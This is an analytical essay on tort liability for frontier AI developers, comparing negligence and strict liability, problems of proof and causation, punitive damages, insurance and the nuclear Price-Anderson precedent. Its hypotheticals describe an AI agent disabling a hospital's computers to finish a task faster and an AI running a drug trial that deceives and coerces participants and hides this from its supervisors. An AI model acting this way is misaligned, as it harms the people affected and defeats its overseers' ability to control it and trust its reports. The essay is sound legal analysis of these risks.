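Negligence and strict liability also differ in what a victim has to prove. In a civil suit, the plaintiff must usually show that each element of the claim is more likely true than not, according to an article in Lawfare. This can be difficult against a frontier developer, because most of the evidence about how it trained, tested and released a model is in its own files. Under strict liability, the plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless or that its carelessness caused the injury. Under either rule, though, the plaintiff has to show that this developer's model caused the injury.

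### Proving carelessness without looking inside the model

An engineer can find a crack in a brake line, but nobody can reliably examine a model's weights and find the mistake that made it give dangerous advice. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) opposes strict liability for all AI harm but concedes that this difficulty makes the idea tempting, since it is hard to see how anyone could prove a defect in billions or trillions of "inscrutable numbers". Lior adds that AI companies often claim they cannot know how their own system reached a harmful decision.

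Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin made an influential version of this argument about self-driving cars. They argued that disputes about blame would become examinations of "esoteric, alleged engineering failures" (quoted in Ramakrishnan), which would heavily burden courts and accident victims.

Ramakrishnan replies that courts seldom need to know how a system works internally. In suits over the design of ordinary cars, they consider the manufacturer's policies, its deliberate decisions about what to sell, and how many people have died in that type of car. When someone sues an employer for supervising a worker carelessly, the court looks at accident rates and the quality of the training, and doesn't need a neuroscientist to explain the worker's mistake. In the earlier misuse example, the power company could likewise rely on the developer's test results, reports of earlier jailbreaks, and an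 email in which a manager rejected the $5 million monitoring system, without anyone having to interpret the model's weights.

This reply is convincing when the plaintiff criticises a decision that people made and recorded, but weaker when the plaintiff claims that a different training method would have produced a safer model, because experts then have to explain how training shapes behaviour. Strict liability may not fully avoid the problem of opacity. Lior considers foreseeability necessary for both strict liability and negligence claims, so a developer might argue under either rule that nobody could have predicted what the model did.

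Plaintiffs also need to obtain the evidence and find someone to explain it. Discovery lets them demand relevant documents from the defendant before trial, but if the judge dismisses the suit at the outset, they may never see those documents. Ramakrishnan expects a shortage of willing expert witnesses. Former employees of the frontier developers founded and largely staff many of the leading independent testing organisations, and they may still own shares in those companies or have friends there. The organisations also rely on voluntary cooperation for access to the developers' models, and academics have their own reasons to stay on good terms with the industry. A plaintiff might therefore have the right documents but no qualified witness to explain them to the jury.

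### Inferring carelessness from the accident itself

Negligence law has an old doctrine for cases where evidence is missing, called *res ipsa loquitur* (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself"). Barrels of flour seldom fall out of warehouse windows when people handle them properly, so if one falls on a passer-by, the jury may conclude that somebody in the warehouse was careless, even if the victim cannot say who or how.

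One traditional version of res ipsa loquitur requires the plaintiff to show that the defendant had exclusive control of the object that caused the injury. Ramakrishnan thinks control helps little in AI cases because it does not distinguish careful developers from careless ones. The Third Restatement's version suits AI better. It lets a jury infer negligence if the accident is of a kind that ordinarily happens because people in the defendant's position are negligent. But judges have seen few accidents involving frontier models, so they may not know what ordinarily causes such accidents.

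Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a more specific rule, the malfunction inference. If a model behaves in a plainly faulty way, the plaintiff would not need further evidence of breach to get the case to a jury. Many states already have a similar rule for malfunctioning products, but that existing rule would not help a victim whose claim falls outside products liability.

Ramakrishnan suggests two definitions of a malfunction, which courts could use separately or together. Under the first, a model malfunctions if it acts much as a person would and does something that would be a serious crime or intentional tort if a person did it. Under the second, it malfunctions if it violates a clear expectation of safety held by its user or third parties. A model that encourages a user to kill himself would meet both definitions. He considers such behaviour strong evidence that the developer either neglected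 a precaution that would have revealed the tendency or knew of it and released the model anyway.

The inference could have a weaker or a stronger effect. In the earlier example, an AI agent disables a hospital's computers to finish an innocent task sooner. In the weaker form, the hospital can take its case to the jury without evidence of how the developer tested the agent. The jury may find the developer negligent because of what the agent did, or believe the developer's evidence of care. In the stronger form, the jury must find the developer negligent unless the developer proves that it took reasonable care.

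The power company's position is less certain in the misuse example, because the model did what its user wanted. If the model carried out the attack itself, the same conduct by a person would be a crime, and the company could argue that the inference applies. If the model only answered a series of apparently harmless questions about software, the company would find it much harder to call that behaviour a malfunction.

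The inference depends on the assumption that careful developers' models rarely misbehave so badly. That seems reasonable for a chatbot that readily encourages suicide, but more doubtful for an agent that causes harm in a way no existing test could have revealed, the kind of failure that most concerns Weil. In such cases the stronger form, like other rules that make a developer prove it took care, would come close to strict liability. Courts would also have to avoid treating every failed safeguard as a malfunction, because doing so would create the "perfection tax" that Geistfeld criticises.

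### Proving that the missing precaution would have helped

A plaintiff who proves breach must still connect it to the injury. Suppose the developer of the agent that disabled the hospital's computers had skipped a standard evaluation of whether the agent breaks into other people's systems. Even if the jury agrees that skipping the evaluation was careless, the hospital has to show three things:

- the evaluation would have revealed the agent's tendency to break into computers;
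- the developer would have responded, for example by delaying the release or adding a safeguard;
- that response would have prevented this particular intrusion.

Even good evidence on each point may not be enough. If each is 70% likely, assuming the ones before it are true, the chance that all three are true is about 34% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). A jury that reasoned this way would have to find for the developer, because the evaluation probably would not have prevented the harm to the hospital.

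Ramakrishnan reports that Weil uses a similar example to argue for strict liability. In it, a developer carelessly fails to test a model, and the model then gives someone physically harmful advice. Weil expects that the victim often couldn't prove that the test would have made a difference, because nobody can trace how the missing test led, through the model's inner workings, to the advice. Under strict liability, the victim would have to prove only that the advice caused the injury.

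Courts have faced this difficulty before and have often made proof easier for plaintiffs. In cases about missing warnings, for example, the plaintiff can rarely prove that she would have obeyed a warning she never received. Many courts therefore presume that people would have followed an adequate warning (the "heeding presumption"), so a plaintiff can reach the jury with fairly weak evidence on this point.

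A court could similarly presume that a developer would have acted on an alarming test result. To rebut this presumption, the developer would have to argue that it would have released the agent even after learning that it broke into computers. That argument would make its conduct look worse and might expose it to punitive damages.

A broader principle comes from *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a case about a prescription drug overdose. Judge Guido Calabresi wrote that if an act is negligent because it increases the chance of a particular type of accident, and that type of accident then happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. The hospital could argue that skipping the evaluation was negligent because it made this type of intrusion more likely. Ramakrishnan thinks Calabresi's version may be unusually generous to plaintiffs, but finds similar leniency throughout negligence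 law.

Some courts have gone further. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a sailor fell overboard, and his shipmates noticed his absence more than five hours after anyone had last seen him. The captain did not turn back to search. Although nobody could show that a search would have found the sailor alive, a federal appeals court held the shipowner liable for full damages.

In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and his young son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard. The California Supreme Court required the motel to prove that its negligence had not caused the deaths. A lifeguard might have saved the swimmers and would also have witnessed what happened. Similarly, an evaluation that an AI developer skipped could have prevented an accident and would also have left a record of how the model behaved.

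Judges have room to be lenient on causation because juries usually decide breach and causation together and give a single, unexplained verdict. Ramakrishnan observes that a plaintiff with strong evidence of carelessness can therefore expect some leeway on causation. The Third Restatement reports that many courts are lenient when the defendant's wrongdoing is clear, especially if the plaintiff has gathered all the evidence she reasonably can.

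These precedents seriously weaken Weil's argument, but judges may hesitate to extend them to AI because experts may disagree about how often an evaluation detects a dangerous tendency. A lifeguard's job is much easier to understand. The precedents' leniency also helps plaintiffs least when the developer was only slightly careless.

Strict liability avoids the dispute over the skipped evaluation, but the plaintiff must still prove that the model made a difference. An attacker might have succeeded without the model's help, and a teenager who killed himself after talking to a chatbot might already have been severely depressed. Ramakrishnan argues that evidence of carelessness often persuades judges to let a jury decide such uncertain cases. If fault no longer mattered, judges might quietly consider it anyway. They might also dismiss more cases for lack of proof of causation, though Ramakrishnan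 admits that this is speculative.

### Identifying an open-weight model

Even under strict liability, the victim has to know whose model was involved before it can sue the developer. If the attacker used a model on its developer's servers, the developer may have a record of the requests. If the attacker ran an open-weight model on his own computer, the developer has no such record, and the attacker can delete the model afterwards. The power company's investigators might recover the malicious code but be unable to tell which model wrote it, or whether any model did.

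Courts have occasionally let plaintiffs recover without identifying the company that injured them. *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) involved DES, a drug prescribed to pregnant women. Some of their daughters later developed cancer and could not find out which of many manufacturers had made the pills their mothers took. The California Supreme Court allowed claims against several manufacturers, with each paying in proportion to its market share.

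Market-share liability fits AI badly. The manufacturers in *Sindell* used the same formula for the drug, but open-weight models differ in their abilities and safeguards, so one may be much more likely than another to have enabled a given attack. People also copy the models freely, so there are no reliable market-share figures. The power company would have a stronger case if it could show that only one openly available model was capable of the attack at the time.

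The difficulty of identifying models can also encourage developers to publish them. Suppose a developer could host its model, with a 1% chance of a $1 billion accident, or publish the weights, with a 2% chance. The victim could identify the model 90% of the time if the developer hosts it but only 20% of the time if the developer publishes it. Suppose too that a jury would consider hosting the model reasonable but publishing it careless, and that the victim could prove everything else. The developer's expected payments would be:

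| Release | Expected harm | Payment under strict liability | Payment under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | $10 million | $9 million | $0 |
| Open-weight | $20 million | $4 million | $4 million |

Strict liability makes it cheaper for the developer to publish the weights than to host the model, even though publishing them doubles the expected harm, while negligence makes hosting cheaper. Ramakrishnan makes this argument without numbers. He acknowledges that the need to prove causation favours open-weight release under both rules, but notes that under negligence a developer must also consider that a jury may find the release careless.

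Negligence loses this advantage if juries would consider publishing the weights reasonable, because the developer would then expect to pay nothing either way. It also loses the advantage if victims can almost never identify an open-weight model, because a developer that publishes its weights is then unlikely to be held liable under any rule that requires the victim to prove which model caused the harm.

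### Whether developers look for dangers

Companies can also influence what evidence exists. If a developer's tests show that its model can help someone attack a power grid, the results may later help a victim prove that the model caused such an attack, and they also show that the developer knew of the danger. Punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness. Weil described recklessness on the AXRP podcast as something like really bad negligence. A developer that found the danger and released the model anyway is easier to portray as reckless than one that never tested for it.

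Ramakrishnan notes that makers of toxic substances have faced the same incentive to stay ignorant. Federal regulators can require chemical companies to test their products and carmakers to recall dangerous vehicles. He thinks the incentive may be stronger for AI because no comparable regulation covers AI development. The disclosure laws in California and New York only partly fill this gap.

Negligence partly counteracts this incentive, since skipping a common test is evidence of breach. It does less to encourage new tests, because a jury might not blame a developer for skipping one, and running it could reveal an embarrassing danger.

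Under strict liability, a developer has to pay for accidents even if it was careful, so it has reason to run any test that leads to a cheap repair. However, proof that its model caused the harm becomes more damaging to the developer, because the victim no longer has to prove carelessness as well. Ramakrishnan notes that evidence of bad conduct would also still matter, because it could lead to punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. A legislature could abolish those awards, but he thinks this would remove too much of the incentive to be careful.

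The type of investigation probably matters more than Ramakrishnan's general comparison suggests. Strict liability gives a developer good reason to test an unreleased model that it can still repair. Neither strict liability nor negligence gives it much financial reason to search old logs for people its model has already hurt, because the search may only produce new plaintiffs. Developers sometimes investigate past incidents voluntarily, as Anthropic did after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, but outsiders cannot count on every developer to do so.

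### What lawsuits reveal

Lawsuits can reveal hidden evidence. Jacob and Shapira, in *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules* (2022), argue that negligence suits do this better than strict liability suits. In the 1990s, when several countries were considering changes to their malpractice laws, doctors' organisations lobbied to replace negligence with strict liability, even though the change would have made it easier for patients to win. Jacob and Shapira explain that insurance usually pays the damages, but a doctor cannot insure against losing patients after a court finds that she practises below her profession's standards.

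In a negligence suit, lawyers examine whether the defendant could have avoided the accident and how its precautions compared with those of its competitors. In a strict liability suit, they may need to show only that the defendant's activity caused the harm, so customers, employees and regulators learn less from the suit. Jacob and Shapira give the example of cyberattacks, which are now so common that people learn little about a company from the fact that it was attacked. Those who do business with the company need to know whether it had proper defences.

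Jacob and Shapira think the value of an inquiry into fault can justify negligence even for dangerous new technologies, contrary to the usual view. After a fatal crash involving a Tesla on Autopilot in May 2016, journalists blamed the car's sensors, and the company's share price fell by 3% in a day. Seven months later, federal investigators found no defect in the car's collision-avoidance system and attributed the crash to the driver, who had ignored repeated warnings. News coverage then became much more favourable to Tesla. The example shows why an inquiry into fault is useful, but this one was carried out by a regulator rather than through a lawsuit. Jacob and Shapira answer that regulators lack the resources to investigate every accident.

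Their argument also counts against the malfunction inference, because a plaintiff who can win by describing the model's behaviour has less need to investigate the developer. Ramakrishnan rejects this objection. He thinks it would be wrong to make someone with a strong claim pay for an expensive investigation just because the public would benefit from the results. He also expects plaintiffs to investigate anyway, since evidence of serious wrongdoing can increase their damages. Adam Raine's parents, for example, allege in their suit over his suicide that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week to launch its model before a competing Google product. But the Raines also have a negligence claim to prove, so their suit is limited evidence of what plaintiffs would do under strict liability.

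The public learns little if the evidence stays secret. Jacob and Shapira consider mandatory arbitration worse than a secret settlement, because a settlement reached after the victim sues at least leaves a public complaint. Investigative reporters search for such complaints to see whether many people have accused the same company. Jacob and Shapira suggest that courts could automatically release basic information about earlier suits once enough people had sued a company over the same defect. In their example, when a fifth family sued over a child's car seat, the court would release details of the previous four suits.

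They also accept that their argument is weaker when potential victims cannot use the information to avoid the defendant. Unlike a patient who can choose another surgeon, a power company cannot choose which model a criminal uses to attack it. Evidence of carelessness could still lead a developer's customers to leave or a regulator to act, although customers may care less about a danger to strangers than to themselves.

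### Requiring developers to keep and share records

Some of these problems would be easier to solve if developers had to record their safety decisions when they made them. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) recommends adopting practices from other dangerous industries. Aviation software, for example, must meet a standard that requires documentation throughout its development and use, and authorities can audit the records. The paper proposes that frontier developers document how they balance risks against other goals and why, and that the US government's AI Risk Management Framework provide templates for this.

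Such records could help a plaintiff prove both breach and causation. In the hospital's case, they would show who decided to skip the evaluation and why. If the developer had also committed to delaying any model that failed the evaluation, the hospital would have good evidence that the developer would have delayed this one after a bad result.

Kierans and colleagues argue that documentation benefits responsible developers too. They cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good records of a company's governance can reduce its liability and help it get insurance. But a careless developer has no such reason to keep honest records. Kierans and colleagues suggest a federal certification scheme, following the Price-Anderson Act, that would limit developers' liability in exchange for rigorous safety practices. The limits would encourage developers to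 take part, but they would also leave victims of the worst accidents without full compensation.

Record-keeping can also become an empty formality. Kierans and colleagues cite research finding that formal compliance in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster concealed a habit of overlooking "uncomfortable knowledge". A frontier developer could complete every required form while avoiding the tests most likely to reveal a serious danger.

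Ramakrishnan suggests penalties aimed at that kind of avoidance. A developer that tortiously injured someone would owe extra damages if it had not made reasonable efforts to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired competent, independent investigators to look for such risks. Another proposal would apply when a developer tortiously causes a catastrophe after omitting a precaution that a comparable company used. The developer and its directors could face additional liability if the omission was "plausibly" a cause, which is easier for the plaintiff to prove than that it was probably a cause.

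He doubts that even these penalties could overcome the incentives liability gives developers to avoid finding or revealing dangers. He therefore wants the law to require developers to investigate their models' risks, with government officials or independent experts checking their work before anyone gets hurt. Even thorough developer records would not help the victim of an unidentified open-weight model, because the missing evidence would be on the attacker's computer.

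## When the harm exceeds what the developer can pay

A company can pay victims only what it owns plus what its insurance covers, so any damages beyond that total cost it nothing more. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) is the standard economic analysis of this limit. In one example, an electricity company with $100 million in assets considers building a nuclear power station. An accident could do billions of dollars in damage, but the company would lose only $100 million. It may therefore build a station that is not worth the risk, and then spend too little on running it safely.

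The limit matters for frontier AI because the worst accidents people fear, such as an AI-assisted pandemic, could cost more than any developer could pay.

### How far negligence helps

Ramakrishnan argues that when damages would bankrupt a developer, negligence gives it more reason to be careful than strict liability does. Under negligence, a developer that takes proper precautions owes nothing even if a catastrophe happens, while under strict liability the same precautions only reduce its chance of losing everything.

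He illustrates this with a developer that has $5 billion in assets and a model that might cause $200 billion of harm. Without safety measures, the risk of that harm is 2%. The developer can choose a basic, advanced or comprehensive safety regime, and the table gives the cost of each in millions of dollars. The cost to society is the cost of the regime plus the expected harm. Under strict liability the developer also pays for the regime, but a catastrophe costs it only the $5 billion it has.

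| Safety regime | Price | Remaining risk | Cost to society | Developer's expected cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,010 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 400 | 205 |

Society does best with the comprehensive regime, but a strictly liable developer picks the basic one because it is the cheapest for the developer.

Under negligence, the outcome depends on what courts consider reasonable care. If they require the advanced regime, the developer can pay $50 million and avoid liability, or keep the basic regime at an expected cost of $60 million. It therefore complies, and the cost to society falls by almost half. If courts require the comprehensive regime, complying costs $200 million, while the expected cost of not complying is still $60 million. The developer then keeps the basic regime, as it would under strict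 liability, so requiring the comprehensive regime produces a worse result than requiring the advanced one.

These figures support Ramakrishnan's claim that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the advanced regime, but not his claim that it does the same for the comprehensive regime. No verdict could make the comprehensive regime worth $200 million to a developer that can limit its expected loss to $60 million.

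If courts required the comprehensive regime, a developer would adopt it under negligence once its assets exceeded $30 billion. Under strict liability, it would adopt the regime only once its assets exceeded $37.5 billion. This agrees with Shavell's general result that negligence starts to produce proper care at a lower level of wealth than strict liability does. Both thresholds are far below the $200 billion the developer might owe, but a developer with $5 billion is well short of either.

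Google DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, is worth trillions of dollars and could survive a $200 billion judgment. However, a parent company is not ordinarily liable for its subsidiary's debts, so a wealthy group could try to keep its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets. Shavell suggests extending liability to shareholders or other parties that can control the company causing the harm.

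Economists have also questioned whether negligence always has the advantage. Shavell's 1986 model assumes that care takes effort rather than money. If care costs money, a company that expects to go bankrupt may spend more on safety, because it would otherwise lose that money to its victims. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* concludes that strict liability can then produce more care than negligence. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* finds that negligence may be better than, worse than or as good as strict liability.

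This objection hardly affects Ramakrishnan's example. The developer faces at most a 1% chance of bankruptcy once it has the basic regime in place, so spending another dollar on safety saves it at most a cent in expected payments to victims.

The insolvency limit can also make a developer care less about the size of a catastrophe. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion in damage. Under strict liability the developer prefers the more profitable release, since either accident would ruin it. Under negligence it might choose the safer release, because a jury would be more likely to find that it had taken reasonable care.

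Ramakrishnan adds that negligence strengthens the position of cautious people inside the company. Its chief lawyer can tell the other executives that following the industry's best safety practices may save the company from bankruptcy. Under strict liability, the company would have to pay however careful it had been, so the lawyer could not say this about a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt it. The argument is plausible, but Ramakrishnan cites no evidence of how much influence lawyers have over decisions to release models.

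He accepts that the problem remains severe under negligence, because juries make mistakes and developers cannot be sure what the law requires. Liability can even encourage recklessness after an accident. A developer that expects to lose an enormous lawsuit might rush out a riskier model, hoping to earn enough to survive. If the gamble fails, it loses only assets that would have gone to the first victims anyway.

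### Weil's punitive damages

Weil wants developers to pay for the risk of catastrophes whose losses would be uninsurable, meaning that neither the developer nor its insurers could cover them. Because a court could not collect full damages after such a catastrophe, Weil would have developers pay before one happens. If a smaller accident showed that a model could easily have done much more damage, a court would award punitive damages for the catastrophe that might have happened, in addition to compensation for the actual harm.

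In the basic calculation, the punitive award equals the expected uninsurable harm divided by the chance of an accident small enough for the developer to pay for. Suppose a model carries a one-in-a-million risk of a $10 trillion loss, which is an expected harm of $10 million. If there is a 1% chance of a smaller accident that leads to a successful lawsuit, the punitive award should be $1 billion. A developer deciding whether to release the model then expects to pay 1% of $1 billion, or $10 million, which equals the expected harm from the catastrophe.

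In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a trial of a risky new drug. It cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its human supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. A jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, for an expected harm of $2 billion. Divided among the participants, that would give each of them $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000 in compensation.

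That award is large enough only if an accident of this kind was certain to happen. If the chance was one in ten, a developer facing a $2 billion award would expect to pay only $200 million for the catastrophic risk. The award would have to be $20 billion to raise the expected payment to $2 billion.

Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a fuller formula. A plaintiff's punitive award, S, is

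S = N × (C<sub>P</sub> / C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub> / E<sub>A</sub>).

N is the expected uninsurable harm, C<sub>P</sub> is the plaintiff's compensation, and C<sub>T</sub> is the total compensable harm the developer should have expected to cause. Dividing by C<sub>T</sub> makes the award larger when compensable accidents are unlikely.

The final fraction adjusts for how closely the plaintiff's injury is related to the catastrophic risk. E<sub>P</sub> measures how much the catastrophic risk falls when the developer takes precautions against the plaintiff's kind of injury. It equals 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%. E<sub>A</sub> is the average of this measure across all compensable injuries. The drug-trial participants would get a large award, because a developer that stopped its system deceiving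 people would probably also make a catastrophe less likely. Someone injured by an ordinary arithmetic error by the system would get much less.

Without this adjustment, a developer might eliminate only the small accidents that lead to lawsuits. For example, it could train its model not to deceive people in drug trials without making the model any less likely to deceive them elsewhere.

### Constitutional limits on punitive awards

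Courts would have to change the law considerably to adopt Weil's proposal, dropping the requirement of malice or recklessness and allowing punishment for harm that never happened. Weil acknowledges in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that courts could not make these changes for AI alone, and considers legislation more likely.

A legislature would still have to respect the Constitution. The dispute in the U.S. Supreme Court case *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003) began when Curtis Campbell caused a crash in Utah that killed one man and disabled another. His insurer, State Farm, could have settled the claims for $50,000. Instead, it assured Campbell and his wife that their assets were safe and went to trial, where the verdict was $185,849. State Farm at first refused to pay the amount above $50,000, and its lawyer suggested that the couple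 put their property up for sale.

State Farm eventually paid, but the Campbells sued it for fraud, bad faith and emotional distress. Utah's highest court upheld $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation. The court reasoned in part that State Farm hid its misconduct so well that it would be punished in at most one case in 50,000.

The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the punitive award by six votes to three. It told courts to consider how blameworthy the defendant was and how the award compared with both the actual or potential harm to the plaintiff and the civil penalties for similar conduct. It said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy the Constitution's guarantee of due process, and that the limit may be much lower when the compensation is already substantial. The Court thought about $1 million in punitive damages was probably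 right for the Campbells.

Weil's drug-trial award is 200 times the compensation, a higher ratio than the one the Court rejected. If punitive damages were limited to nine times the compensation, the participants could receive $90 million, less than 5% of the $2 billion he wants. The ratio for his $1 billion award in the simpler example would be in single digits only if the smaller accident had caused more than $100 million of harm.

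The reasoning in *State Farm* is as much of a problem as the ratio. The Court allows judges to consider potential harm, but only to the plaintiff. A drug-trial participant could argue that he might have died in the catastrophe too, but this would not entitle him to damages for the risk to everyone else. The Court also found that the one-in-50,000 estimate had no bearing on whether the award was reasonable. Weil's calculation similarly increases an award because the developer will seldom have to pay one.

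A statute might help by setting large civil penalties for creating catastrophic risks, because courts compare punitive awards with such penalties. Weil also suggests paying part of the damages into an AI safety fund, so that each participant wouldn't receive $20 million for a $100,000 injury. Neither change would clearly remove the constitutional problem.

### Estimating the risk and collecting the award

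Even if the Constitution allowed these awards, a jury would have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. In the simpler example, a one-in-a-million risk leads to a $1 billion award. If an expert persuades the jury that the risk was one in 100,000, the award becomes $10 billion.

Weil suggests that testers identify specific ways a model could cause a catastrophe. For each, they would estimate the chance that the model is capable of it and the chance that a capable model would do it. Adding up the expected harm would give a minimum for N. The jury would have to judge what a reasonable developer could have known at the time of release, not what became clear after the accident.

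Weil also argues that regulators need similar estimates to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, and must make them earlier and with less information. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, accepts the aim but not the method, and expects courts' estimates to vary so widely that developers might see hiring good lawyers as a safer investment than improving their safety measures.

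On the AXRP podcast, Weil said that juries need not be accurate as long as they do not consistently guess too high or too low. But even if juries are right on average, a developer will pay too little on average if it cannot pay the larger awards in full. Suppose the right award is $4 billion, and juries are equally likely to award $1 billion or $7 billion. A developer with $5 billion pays either $1 billion or $5 billion, an average of $3 billion. Insolvency limits its overpayment to $1 billion when juries guess too high, but it still underpays by $3 billion when they guess too low.

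Some of the correct awards would also be too large to collect. In Ramakrishnan's example, the developer has $5 billion in assets, and the basic regime leaves a 1% risk of a $200 billion catastrophe. If a smaller accident also has a 1% chance, the punitive award would have to be $200 billion, far more than the developer could pay. Smaller accidents would have to be 40 times as likely as the catastrophe for the award to fall to $5 billion, and more likely still to leave money for compensating the victims.

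Weil calls such accidents "warning shots" and admits that his proposal works badly if developers expect few of them. If a model behaved well until it could do enormous damage, courts would have no earlier case in which to punish its developer. The proposal works better for models whose dangerous tendencies often show up on a small scale.

### Compulsory insurance

Requiring developers to buy insurance would also put more money at risk. Without a requirement, they may buy too little. Shavell gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might owe $100,000. If he buys full insurance, 70% of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

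If the law requires insurance and the insurer can see how careful the developer is, the premium gives the developer a reason to be careful. In Ramakrishnan's example, full insurance priced at the expected harm would cost $2 billion with the basic regime, $1 billion with the advanced one and $200 million with the comprehensive one. The developer would choose the comprehensive regime under strict liability. It would also do so under negligence if courts required that regime, and would then pay almost nothing for insurance because a careful developer owes no damages.

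No insurer is likely to sell a $200 billion policy. Weil said on the AXRP podcast in 2024 that the largest policies cover about $10 billion, although his paper had treated losses of up to $1 trillion as insurable. The host estimated that $10 billion would cover about 1,000 deaths.

A $10 billion policy would still help by moving a strictly liable developer from the basic regime to the advanced one. Counting the premium and the developer's own $5 billion, the basic regime would cost the developer $160 million, the advanced one $125 million and the comprehensive one $215 million. The comprehensive regime would be the cheapest only if the policy covered more than $32.5 billion.

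These calculations assume that the insurer knows which regime the developer has adopted and how much risk remains. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, shows that when the insurer lacks this information, compulsory insurance can make people less careful, because the policy protects the developer's own money and the premium does not fall when the developer improves its safety. An insurer can check whether a developer encrypts its model's weights, but it would find it much harder to judge whether the developer has tested the model well enough for signs of deception.

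Shavell also considers requiring companies to hold a minimum amount of assets before they may carry on a dangerous activity. This does not weaken their incentive to be careful, but it excludes companies that could pay for the expected harm though not for the worst accident. A start-up with a promising and fairly safe model might have to close, while a reckless company with more money could continue.

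Like Weil, van der Merwe and colleagues see advantages in compulsory insurance, partly because a company may respond more reliably to a premium due now than to a lawsuit that may never come. But they note that insurers usually cap what they will pay, and may be unwilling to cover unprecedented catastrophes at all.

Insurers are already becoming more cautious about ordinary business uses of AI. Since January 2026, they have been able to use new standard clauses from Verisk, which drafts policy wording for much of the American industry, to exclude injuries and damage caused by generative AI from general liability policies. Some specialist cover exists, such as Munich Re's insurance for companies against AI systems that perform worse than promised, but this is very different from insuring a developer against a catastrophe.

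CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains how, in a healthier insurance market, companies could adopt better safeguards to get lower premiums, and insurers could learn which safeguards work and turn them into industry standards. Insurers need a steady supply of claims to learn from, so this process is more likely to help with faulty customer-service agents than with AI-assisted pandemics.

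### Whether wider liability makes insurance too expensive

Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could leave the people it is meant to protect worse off. Suppose a patient's health insurance already covers treatment for an injury that an AI system might cause. A strictly liable developer would also buy liability insurance for that injury and pass on the cost in higher prices, so the public would pay for two kinds of insurance against one loss. Strict liability may still prevent some accidents, but Geistfeld thinks people lose overall if they value the added safety less than the extra insurance costs them.

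Logue emphasises a different weakness of relying on people's own insurance. Health and disability insurers do not charge customers more for using risky AI products, so they have no financial reason to avoid those products. Logue therefore supports no-fault liability for physical injuries caused by AI. If developers have to pay for these injuries, the price of dangerous products rises and people use them less.

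Geistfeld's concern is most persuasive for common injuries that health insurance already covers. It is less persuasive for catastrophes, because a disaster that bankrupted the developer might also bankrupt many of the victims' insurers. Also, strict liability would raise prices mainly for people who use the model, and if a criminal uses it to attack the grid, the power company's customers may not be among them.

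### The nuclear precedent

The Price-Anderson Act, on which Henson would model AI liability, is the best-known American attempt to insure against accidents too large for one company. Since 2024, each commercial nuclear power site has had to carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of every large reactor in the country must contribute, up to about $166 million for each reactor. Together, the insurance and contributions would provide roughly $16 billion. Operators are not liable beyond that amount, although Congress can provide more compensation. In 2024 Congress extended the scheme to 2065.

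The pool works because the United States has more than 90 large reactors. If only five frontier developers shared the cost of a similar fund, each might have to contribute more than $3 billion after an accident. This would give developers a strong reason to worry about one another's safety practices, but several might be unable to pay.

Weil objects that capping liability would weaken developers' incentives to take precautions. This objection applies to a company as rich as Alphabet, which could pay far more than a $16 billion cap. But a developer with $5 billion could not pay $16 billion anyway, so the cap would not weaken its incentives, and compulsory insurance below the cap could strengthen them. Weil's better reason for rejecting the nuclear model is that regulators know which precautions to require of a power station but not of an AI developer.

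Trout criticises how the government priced its promise to cover nuclear losses. The fee was a fixed amount multiplied by a plant's maximum power output, so an operator could not reduce it by running the plant more safely. For AI, Trout proposes a compulsory government scheme in which developers pay a fee for each large training run, based on the run's estimated risk. Outside experts and developers would supply the estimates. To encourage honesty, the government would reward answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents as a group predicted. The government could also exclude a developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee, so that developers could not lower their own fees.

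The main advantage of such a fee is that the developer pays before anything goes wrong. The government could charge a developer that has $5 billion for risking $200 billion in harm without bankrupting it, and the developer would have reason to adopt the comprehensive regime if that lowered its fee enough. But the government would still need good estimates of the risk, and Trout acknowledges that the survey method needs more testing. The fee could also discourage developers from risking human extinction, although compensation would be impossible afterwards.

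### Tort law or advance regulation

In 2024, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung argued that tort law should fill the gap until governments regulate frontier AI properly, and should then support that regulation. They would probably choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one, partly because a developer can't pay more in damages than it has. A regulator can require the comprehensive regime as a condition of releasing a model, no matter how little the developer stands to lose in court.

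They add that competition may favour developers who underestimate the danger. If ten companies could build the same risky model, the first to release it may be the one that most underestimates the risk. A safety rule would apply to that company whatever it believed about the risk.

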